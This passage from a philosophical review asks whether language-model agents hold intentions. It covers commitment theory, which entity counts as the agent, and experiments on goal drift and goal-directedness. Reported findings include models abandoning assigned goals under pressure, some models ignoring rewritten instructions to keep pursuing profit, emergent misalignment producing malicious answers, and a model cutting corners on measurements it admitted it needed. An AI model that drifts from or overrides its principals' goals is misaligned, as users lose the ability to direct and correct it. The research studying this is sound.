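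Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of believing it is about to do the action and then immediately doing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. In Chisholm's example, a nephew who intends to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew didn't believe he was about to kill his uncle, so he didn't do what he intended.

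Suppose that on Monday a woman called Ana asks an AI agent to get her from London to Lisbon for a meeting on Thursday morning. Let *φ* be "Ana is in Lisbon by Wednesday night". The agent books an afternoon flight for Wednesday, and on Tuesday the airline cancels it. *φ* is still false, but other flights leave on Wednesday, so the agent has no reason to think it impossible. If the agent has a persistent goal, it will keep the goal and look for another way to get her there. It may give up the smaller goal of putting her on the afternoon flight, which is now impossible. Other news would have other effects:

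| News | What the agent now believes | The goal of getting Ana to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lands in Lisbon on Wednesday | *φ* is true | The agent may drop it |
| A storm closes every route until Thursday | *φ* is impossible | The agent may drop it |
| The meeting moves online | *φ* is false but possible | The agent must keep it |

The last row is absurd, since Ana no longer has a reason to travel. Rao and Georgeff call an agent with this kind of commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also allow a *relativized* commitment, which the agent may drop if it stops believing some further condition, such as that the meeting is in Lisbon.

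How the agent understands its task matters a great deal. If *φ* were "Ana has a ticket", the agent could drop the goal on Monday as soon as the airline confirmed the booking, and would have no goal to return to when the flight was cancelled. An agent whose scaffold ends the loop after a successful booking behaves this way.

According to *Intention is commitment with expectation*, a thesis that tries to repair the theory, Munindar Singh showed that the theory contains inconsistencies and permits absurd scenarios. Another difficulty is that whether someone has a persistent goal now depends on what she does later. If the dieter with the doughnut abandons her diet without thinking it achieved or impossible, then by this definition she never had a persistent goal of eating healthily, though we would more naturally say that she had an intention and failed to keep it. The definition is best read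 as describing how a fully committed agent behaves, and it doesn't explain what keeps the agent committed.

### Whether anything lasts long enough

Ana's goal can last from Monday to Tuesday only if something preserves it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that agents built on language models contain anything stable enough to do this. They argue that we should credit a system with plans only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it as the same agent within and across sessions, and describe it without contradiction.

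They think four features of language models undermine these conditions. A model stores nothing between interactions, so on Tuesday it has no information about Ana unless someone puts Monday's request back into its input. Its outputs are partly random, so it might rebook her flight in one run and only apologise in another. Small changes in the wording of its input can change what it does. And it interacts with the world only through descriptions in tokens, which may leave something out.

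The randomness is not a serious problem. If two runs from the same text end differently, there may be two agents with a shared past, and each could still keep its own commitments. Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that the text can supply the missing memory, but answer that any persistence then depends on whoever selects and edits the text, not on the model. That is true, but it shows only that the model by itself isn't the agent. They accept that outside institutions such as the law give companies a stable identity, so it is hard to see why a scaffold couldn't do the same for an AI agent.

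The sensitivity to wording is more worrying, because a system that drops an intention when someone rephrases an email hasn't settled on a course of action. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Perrier and Bennett reasonably propose measuring such properties before, during and after deployment.

### Candidates for the agent

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls the thing we talk to a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to the extracts in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat. The standard is deliberately low, which lets Chalmers ask which entity we are dealing with without first settling whether it has a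 mind.

The candidates differ in how well they could hold the intention to get Ana to Lisbon.

| Candidate | What it is | Could it hold the intention? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights and the function they define | No: Ana's request doesn't change them |
| A physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | Hardly: it serves many conversations, and hers may move elsewhere |
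| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | Yes, until the conversation ends or the model changes |
| A thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far | Yes, even if the model changes |
| A persona | The character that the model presents | Only together with a record of her request |
| The whole system | Model, scaffold and stored memory | Yes, across conversations, if the memory works |

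*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chalmers wants the entity a user talks to to be one that processes the conversation itself, persists through it, and has reasonably coherent apparent beliefs and desires. Hardware does badly on persistence, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. Chalmers chooses the thread, because a conversation seems to continue even when a company switches it to another model halfway through.

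Congdon objects that one could swap models after every token and still get a coherent reply, so threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. He also cites "mixture of experts" models, which send different tokens through different sets of weights. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that all tokens in these models share the same attention layers, so the processing is less fragmented than Congdon suggests. His hypothetical of swapping whole models is harder to dismiss, and how we should judge it depends on what passes from one model to the next.

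### A rhyme planned in advance

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks very little carries over even between two steps of the same model. As Beckmann and Butlin present his view, only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one part of a conversation to the next. They provide much less continuity than the memories, desires and traits that connect a person's past with her present, and Birch calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion.

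Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also connects the steps. In Llama 3 70B, the processing of token 101 can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of keys and values in each of 80 layers. This gives 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Having many connections doesn't amount to having an intention, but they also describe a case in which the connections carry something like a plan.

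In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude completes a rhyme. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Attention carried the feature forward, and the feature steered the choice of words toward that ending. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the feature played the essential role of an intention, because it came before the action, guided it and brought about the outcome it represented.

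This is much better evidence than a finished poem would be, since the model could have picked a rhyming last word by luck. It also contrasts with Shkolnikov's guessing game, in which the model's claim to have chosen a number didn't show that it had chosen one. But the plan lasted for only seven words, and a persistent goal would also have to survive obstacles. One useful test would be to force an unsuitable word into the middle of the line and see whether the model still found a way to end with "rabbit".

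Beckmann and Butlin overstate their case against Birch when they say that attention carries far more than the transcript could preserve. As they explain, when a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually rebuilds the stored keys and values by processing the transcript again. But the transcript alone doesn't determine the plan, because another model could form a different plan from the same words. If a company switched models after "His hunger", the new one might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models contains two successive minds, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

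The difference is smaller for Ana's trip because her request is written in the thread, where any competent model that takes over can read it. A system's written goals can survive a change of model, but plans that exist only in its internal vectors probably won't. The thread is therefore a reasonable candidate for holding the intention to get her to Lisbon, but a poor one for holding the plan to end a line with "rabbit".

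### The character the model presents

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the agent is a persona, a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. One reason is emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it also gave malicious answers on unrelated topics, such as naming Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. The training seems to have moved the model toward a character it could already play.

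Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared the internal vectors for those roles. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model "likes" a task. When the model played its usual assistant persona, the direction responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but when it played a malicious persona, the direction responded strongly to phishing. This suggests that if models have preferences at all, those preferences belong to a character rather than to the weights.

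Values are easier to attribute to a persona than intentions to do specific tasks, though, because the same helpful assistant appears in a huge number of conversations and only one of them mentions Ana. Beckmann and Butlin's narrower option, a persona within one virtual instance, avoids this problem. That option also allows one conversation to contain two agents. If someone tricked Ana's assistant into playing a villain on Tuesday, her request would still be in the text, but the villain might not intend to carry it out.

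### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, would reject this search for the right entity. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, rather than a property that an individual has more or less of. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the legal context. In some languages, grammar can reveal these attributions. Samoan speakers, for example, mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot described it as agent-like and others did not.

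Like Véliz, they worry that calling a model an agent could let its makers escape blame. The choice between candidates does affect who can be blamed. If Ana's agent was a thread that ended on Monday evening, it can't be held responsible for the missed meeting on Thursday, but the company that designed the system still can.

However, people can disagree about what counts as an agent even if there is a correct answer, just as they once disagreed about whether whales were fish. Who regards the system as an agent doesn't affect whether it looks for another flight on Tuesday, or the process that makes it look. Timaite and Castelle's account explains who gets treated as accountable more convincingly than it explains what makes a goal persist.

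### Goal drift

Researchers have tested directly whether AI agents keep their goals over long runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, made four language models from 2024 the managers of a simulated stock portfolio. Each model's opening instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then made the case for profit instead, without ever telling the model to change its goal. The score for drift was

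GD = *s*(baseline) − *s*(test)

where *s* is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal. If it invested 80% in such stocks without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as zero and averaged over 20 runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's one and only goal. Some of the drift under the plainer instructions may not have been a failure. A human manager getting a stream of emails from unhappy stakeholders might reasonably reconsider what the fund was for. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the agent may have had a relativized commitment and come to doubt the condition it depended on. We can't tell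 from the score whether this happened or the agent simply lost track of the goal.

In a harder test that avoids much of this ambiguity, Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then to return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought for profit than at choosing new ones.

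Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages and actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of such examples. This is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that the models were continuing the pattern of behaviour in their context. That would be closer to habit than to the intention of Bratman's basketball player, who goes to the court because he has already decided to, not because he went yesterday.

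Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B the stronger kind of instruction and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

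This experiment also bears on whether the agent is the thread or the virtual instance. Each run was a single thread in which a second model took over from the first. The second model often continued what the first had been doing, working from the record alone, which gives some support to Chalmers. But whether it continued depended on which model took over, as Beckmann and Butlin would expect.

Some of the models that took over stated the right goal and bought the right new stocks but kept the old, wrong ones. This looks like weakness of will, though a misunderstanding explains part of it. GPT-5-mini had trouble only when it wasn't explicit in the instructions that the budget included stocks it already held.

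In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering also switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although no instruction to do so was left in the text. An agent can therefore keep to a goal after someone deletes the request for it, unlike the imaginary coding agent that changed course as soon as its instruction disappeared. But this is hardly a sign of commitment, because a good assistant would notice that the instructions had changed and either follow the new ones or ask about them.

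These results may not carry over to other tasks. Menon and colleagues found different effects in a simulated emergency room and concluded that the influence of an earlier agent's behaviour depends strongly on the setting. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies more realistic programming work, in which agents had to build features while respecting a constraint in their instructions. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. This appeared to depend partly on how well the constraint fitted the model's own values, and also on outside pressure and the length of the accumulated history. If so, values from training help determine which requests a thread will keep to, and neither the text nor the character is enough to explain an agent's persistence.

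### Finite and volatile memory

Before there was much evidence of this kind, Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023) argued in *DeepThought* that a language model's "finite and volatile state" could not support agency. A model's weights are fixed, it can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it begins each new conversation with none of the previous one. They thought models by themselves lacked five of the ten features they associated with agents: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning and purpose.

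A model's finite memory is weak evidence that it can't keep an intention, because human memory is finite too. The memory needs to be large enough for the task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept a goal across 90,000 tokens. The better objection is that the memory is lost when a conversation ends. Ana's agent has to remember her on Tuesday even if the cancellation notice opens a new conversation. But Oliveira and colleagues were writing about models on their own. They proposed adding other modules, including a long-term memory of whatever the system had attended to and an attention schema to direct its focus.

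In a simple memory system, the scaffold saves a note about Ana's trip in a file on Monday. When the cancellation notice arrives, the scaffold searches its files for relevant notes and adds them to the text that the model reads. For the intention to survive, the note has to record the goal as well as the booking, since the model can't infer from "booked the afternoon flight" that Ana must be in Lisbon by Wednesday night. The search has to find that note rather than one about her preference for window seats. The model also has to treat the note as its own commitment, not just as a fact about Ana.

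Something that needs notes can still be an agent, as Leonard Shelby shows, but most people can also check their notes against their own memory. If someone changed "Lisbon" to "Lyon" in Ana's diary, she would probably notice. An agent that relied only on its notes would book a flight to Lyon after the same change. Stored records can also pass on bad habits, as GPT-4o mini's history did when other models took over from it.

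Continual learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights while in use, would be a more thorough remedy. Oliveira and colleagues appeal to a theory that the brain learns in two ways. The hippocampus quickly records single events, and the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them. A file of notes resembles the fast system, but a model with fixed weights has no equivalent of the slow one. Ana's trip doesn't require continual learning, and storing her trip in weights that serve millions of other customers would even be a mistake. Slow learning matters more for becoming a different sort of agent, such as one that has learned from many cancelled flights to leave more time.

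There is still little evidence about how memory, tools and action affect a model's cognitive status, so van Duijn and colleagues discuss the question mostly in theory in their textbook of October 2026. An AI agent with a memory system need not lose its state when a conversation ends, but that doesn't show that the agent treats what it has stored as settled.

They also make the whole system a stronger candidate for being the agent. If Ana asked an assistant to find and buy her a house over two years, it would probably run on several models before it finished, since companies replace their models every few months. The notes and the scaffold would remain as the models changed. Each new model would have to take over a commitment it hadn't made, and in Menon and colleagues' experiments some models were much better than others at recovering the original goal from a record they hadn't produced.

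## How researchers test whether a system pursues goals

If a model takes over a stock portfolio that has drifted from the model's goal and keeps the wrong stocks, it may be pursuing the goal badly or not pursuing it at all. Success also doesn't show how hard a system is trying, since a chess grandmaster who is hardly trying will beat a beginner who is trying as hard as she can.

Many test scores don't separate ability from effort. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a common score for navigation tasks. An agent gets 0 if it doesn't reach its target, and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. If it takes 20 steps where 10 would do, it scores 0.5, whether it couldn't find the short route or never looked for it.

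### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it with the formula

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀])

Here *R* is the model's score on a task, *R*₀ is the score from choosing actions at random, and *R*\* is the best score possible with the model's abilities. E is the average over many attempts.

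Suppose random play scores 0.2, researchers predict a score of 0.8 from a model's known abilities, and the model actually scores 0.5. Its goal-directedness is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, meaning it achieved half the improvement over random play that its abilities should allow. A weaker model with a predicted score of 0.5 that also scores 0.5 gets the maximum of 1. A result above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

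Finding *R*\* is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into smaller ones. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing among blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.25 cm. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest, and used its average result as *R*\*.

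In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while random actions sometimes replaced its own and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and two of the readings were only 0.12 cm apart. It wrote that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them.

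The longer text of the larger tasks doesn't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

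Everitt and colleagues suggest that this something is a willingness to try, but that is less clear. They acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt. The shortfall may also be a habit learned from human writing, in which people measure repeatedly when the height itself is the question, and once when they just want to build something.

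A high score doesn't prove agency either. A thermostat that senses the temperature accurately and switches the heating reliably does exactly as well as those abilities predict, so it would presumably score 1. The measure is useful for comparing systems that we already have some reason to think pursue goals, but not for identifying which systems do.

### A model in a maze

To judge whether an action serves a goal, we need to know what the agent believes about its situation. A woman trying to catch a train may walk away from the station because she is reading her map upside down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

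Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. It had to reach a goal square on a grid by moving up, down, left or right. The researchers wrote the grid as text, with one token per square. Before each move, they gave the model the whole current grid and repeated the instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and in layout from completely open to mazes with no circular paths. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times.

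The model's moves lay on a shortest route 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 67% of its moves were correct in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, exchanging its rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore wasn't relying on an incidental pattern, such as a bias toward moving down and to the right.

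This is reasonable evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but the researchers restated the goal before every move, so the model could keep pursuing it without having to remember it. They had also tried grids in which fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen, but gave up because the models did so badly. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and walked toward dead ends it had already discovered. Its written reasoning was mostly about its current position, with very little about what it had already done.

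### Reading the map inside the model

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads information out of a model's internal vectors. The probe took a vector from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to produce a map.

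The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. The maps nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but they often marked its neighbours too, and they showed walls poorly. Still, the position rated most likely for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

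The researchers then checked whether the model's moves made sense on its own map, as decoded. In the table, a move is right if it lies on a shortest route. The last column shows how many moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

| Grid | Right on the real grid | Right on the decoded map | Mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
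| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Judging a model's moves against a map decoded from it by a probe is a good way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, but the results don't support the conclusion very strongly. If the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four possible moves are right, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. A comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how many. The real grid also fitted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Moves that were wrong on the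 decoded map were usually right on the real grid, in 87% of cases on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest. Many of the map's errors may therefore come from the probe rather than the model, which can attend directly to the tokens that make up the grid and doesn't have to rely on an imprecise summary at the end of the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from three internal vectors. It had to predict all ten at once, because a decoder that worked move by move could have made up a sensible route by itself. Using vectors from after the model had written out its reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% using vectors from before. Over longer stretches, the earlier vectors were more informative. With them, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared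 with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often run straight, so a decoder could beat random guessing just by repeating one direction. The earlier vectors also gave a better map, with about 75% of squares right, compared with 60% for the later ones. After reasoning, the model seems to focus on its next step.

None of this shows that the map or the plan guides the model. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced internal vectors with vectors from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer did change it, but only when they did so at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't show whether the decoded map matters. They accept that they have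 not yet found a causal link. The steering experiments on belief in Gemma and Llama went further toward establishing one.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test of behaviour or internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is a definition that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It makes a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising for the goal. A mouse that always takes the shortest way to a piece of cheese would count as highly goal-directed, and one that wanders at random would not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

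1. To test for a goal, researchers have to choose a description of the goal and a formal model of the agent.
2. The same behaviour fits many descriptions. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.
3. Its internal states don't settle the matter. Different states can underlie the same goal, and a goal can depend on things outside the agent, as when a mouse is searching for cheese but represents it only as something yellow.
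4. Therefore, a measure of goal-directedness tells us how well a chosen model fits a system, not what the system is like in itself.

They also point out that the usual models assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to anticipate the other's actions, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes goals hard to measure but doesn't make them depend on the observer.

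To support the third premise, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a separate classifier to tell, from a network's weights alone, which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But anyone could have told the networks apart by giving them a few examples to sort, so there was a difference that this method missed. Also, researchers who study language models usually look at the vectors a model computes during a task, as Arghal and colleagues did, and these are often easier to interpret than raw weights.

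We can accept the first premise without accepting the conclusion. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, a speedometer can be right or wrong. Similarly, once we specify the goal as "any cheese", it is a matter of fact whether the mouse would run to a new piece in another corner. Researchers can also test the descriptions in the second premise against each other, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse first. A few descriptions may remain that no experiment could separate, but this happens with people too. A man who orders a beer may never have decided whether he wants this brand or any cold lager, and we don't doubt that he wants a beer.

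Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. But anyone looking for persistence in a simulation still has to decide what the system is persisting in, which means choosing a description of its goal.

The objection does show that researchers who call a system goal-directed have to say which goal they mean and which rival descriptions they have ruled out.

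### Imitation as a rival explanation

When a language model appears to pursue a goal, the most important rival explanation is imitation. A model in a maze may be trying to reach the goal square, or it may be producing the move that a competent player would write down. On most grids, both lead to the same move. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that people who judge agency by behaviour alone may mistake mimicry for agency.

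To tell whether a model is pursuing its stated goal or following a familiar pattern, we need cases where the two lead to different actions. Arghal and colleagues created some by adding keys to their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. On a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

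Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their instructions may also have contributed, since they described how keys work and emphasised that the agent must have one to open a door. The model sometimes left the shortest route because of a key, which counts against the idea that the stated goal fully controlled its moves. It usually stayed on the route, though, and this is evidence against the idea that it was only imitating human players, who tend to pick up every key they see.

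The effect of encouragement is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the first tower task, and its performance improved. Performance got worse when they told the model that its answer didn't matter. We would expect this from a system whose motivation can vary, but also from one that continues text in a plausible way, because people in stories work harder after being encouraged.

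However, a system can both imitate and pursue goals. An actor playing a chess champion can use memorised moves if the script fixes the game, but if he has to beat real opponents in character, he needs to find good moves, and then he is really playing chess. Similarly, a model that imitates a competent problem-solver in situations nobody has written about may need to keep track of the goal and work out how to achieve it. Imitation is a serious alternative explanation only when it is shallow, meaning that the model could produce the behaviour from familiar patterns without representing the goal.

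To test for shallow imitation, researchers could tell the model that the square marked G, usually the goal, is a trap and that it should get as far away as possible. They could also announce halfway through that the goal has moved. If the model adapted immediately on many unfamiliar grids, its behavior would be hard to explain as shallow imitation. If it kept drifting toward G, it would resemble a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has become worthless.

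### Scales of intentionality and autonomy

Other researchers have proposed scales that, unlike Dung's dimensions, are meant to combine several signs of agency into a numerical score.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose (it has a stable objective), foresight (it anticipates consequences), volition (it does things nobody prompted), temporal commitment (it keeps to a plan despite interruptions) and coherence (its steps and explanations fit together). The average score places the system in one of five levels. Level 3 starts at 3.0 and level 4, the highest, at 3.6. In the paper's one example, an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts and revises them without being asked scores about 3.0.

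The test averages the dimensions, so a high score on one can hide the absence of another. A system that scored 4 on everything except volition, where it scored 0, would average 3.2 and reach level 3 even though it never started anything by itself.

A system can also score well on foresight and coherence by imitation. A model trained on thousands of contracts and legal memos can write that a clause exposes the client to liability because lawyers write such things, even if that prediction doesn't affect which clause it chooses. Temporal commitment is harder to fake, since an evaluator can interrupt the system and see what it does next. But models in the goal-drift experiments sometimes seemed to stick to a course only because they were continuing the pattern in their context, and an evaluator could easily score that as commitment.

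Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that systems might simulate the right behaviour during an evaluation. They want to decide how much human oversight a system needs, and the source of the behaviour matters much less for that than for finding out whether the system intended anything. A harmful clause binds the client just as firmly if the model inserted it by imitation.

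*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, focuses more on what systems do when nobody is using them. It covers seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. The levels run from 0 (inert) through 1 (responds when prompted), 2 (follows rules or schedules), 3 (adapts to context) and 4 (acts from its internal state) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals). Each system gets an *active* score for its behaviour during a task and an *ambient* score for its behaviour while idle.

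To reach level 4 while idle, a system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test by doing something that comes from its internal state when there is no user, no scheduled trigger and no event in its surroundings. This requirement is sensible because an engineer could otherwise make any coding agent look autonomous by attaching a timer. Presgraves still allows a timer if it only gives the system time to compute and the content of what follows depends on the system's internal state. A program that posts a quotation every hour stays at level 2.

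| System | Average active score | Average ambient score |
|---|---|---|
| Airi (companion program) | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The most believable result is that Hermes, Manus and Claude Code, which do tasks for their users, work fairly independently during a task but act only on a schedule between tasks. Airi's lead is much less reliable. Presgraves built Airi and was the only scorer. Presgraves had also observed Airi for about eleven months, but scored the other systems provisionally, mostly from documentation. Presgraves discloses all this, and adds that someone who rejected the exception for timers would cap the affected ambient scores at 2.

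That exception allows imitation to pass the test. Suppose a program runs a language model every hour, gives it the diary it has written so far, and asks what is on its mind. At three o'clock it writes a poem about rain. At four it tells the user that it has been worrying about her exam. Nobody could have predicted either output from the timer, and both depend on the stored diary, so the program would seem to pass. But random sampling explains why the outputs are unpredictable, and the model could be imitating the many diaries and friendly messages in its training data. The message would be stronger evidence of a goal if the worry also affected what the model did next, for example if it reminded her to set an alarm and dropped the subject once she said that the exam was cancelled. Similarly, a system can reach level 4 in self-awareness partly by defending a continuous identity, which a model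 can do by playing a character who would defend one.

The Idle-Gap Test also gives the wrong result for some clear cases of human agency. The woman who gets up at five to drive her friend to the airport wakes to an alarm she set in advance, so under the test's rules her behaviour is scheduled and belongs at level 2. Being predictable is much of the point of keeping a promise, so a scale that gives unpredictable activity a higher score isn't a good measure of commitment.

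### A condition on how a system works

Kagan and colleagues try to avoid being fooled by imitation by starting from how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes, in which *I* is a system's input, *R* its response and *ε* random noise:

- *Class I*: *R* = *αI* + *ε*. The system scales its input and has no memory. They place a simple thermostat here.
- *Class II*: *R* = *T*[*I*] + *ε*. The system transforms its input in a way that can depend on the past, but the rule *T* stays fixed.
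- *Class III*: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). The system's own responses change the rule it applies to later inputs.

For example, suppose an amplifier doubles its input but halves its gain whenever its output goes above 10. An input of 6 first produces 12. That output lowers the gain from 2 to 1, so the next input of 6 produces only 6.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't think being in Class III is enough. They show in a simulation that an adaptive memristor meets this necessary condition. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, and the adaptive version also adjusts its own sensitivity.

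However, the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as part of the rule. We could put the amplifier in Class II by treating its gain as part of its memory and giving it the fixed rule "multiply by the current gain, and halve the gain after any output above 10". We could reclassify the adaptive memristor in the same way, because its behaviour follows from a fixed set of equations.

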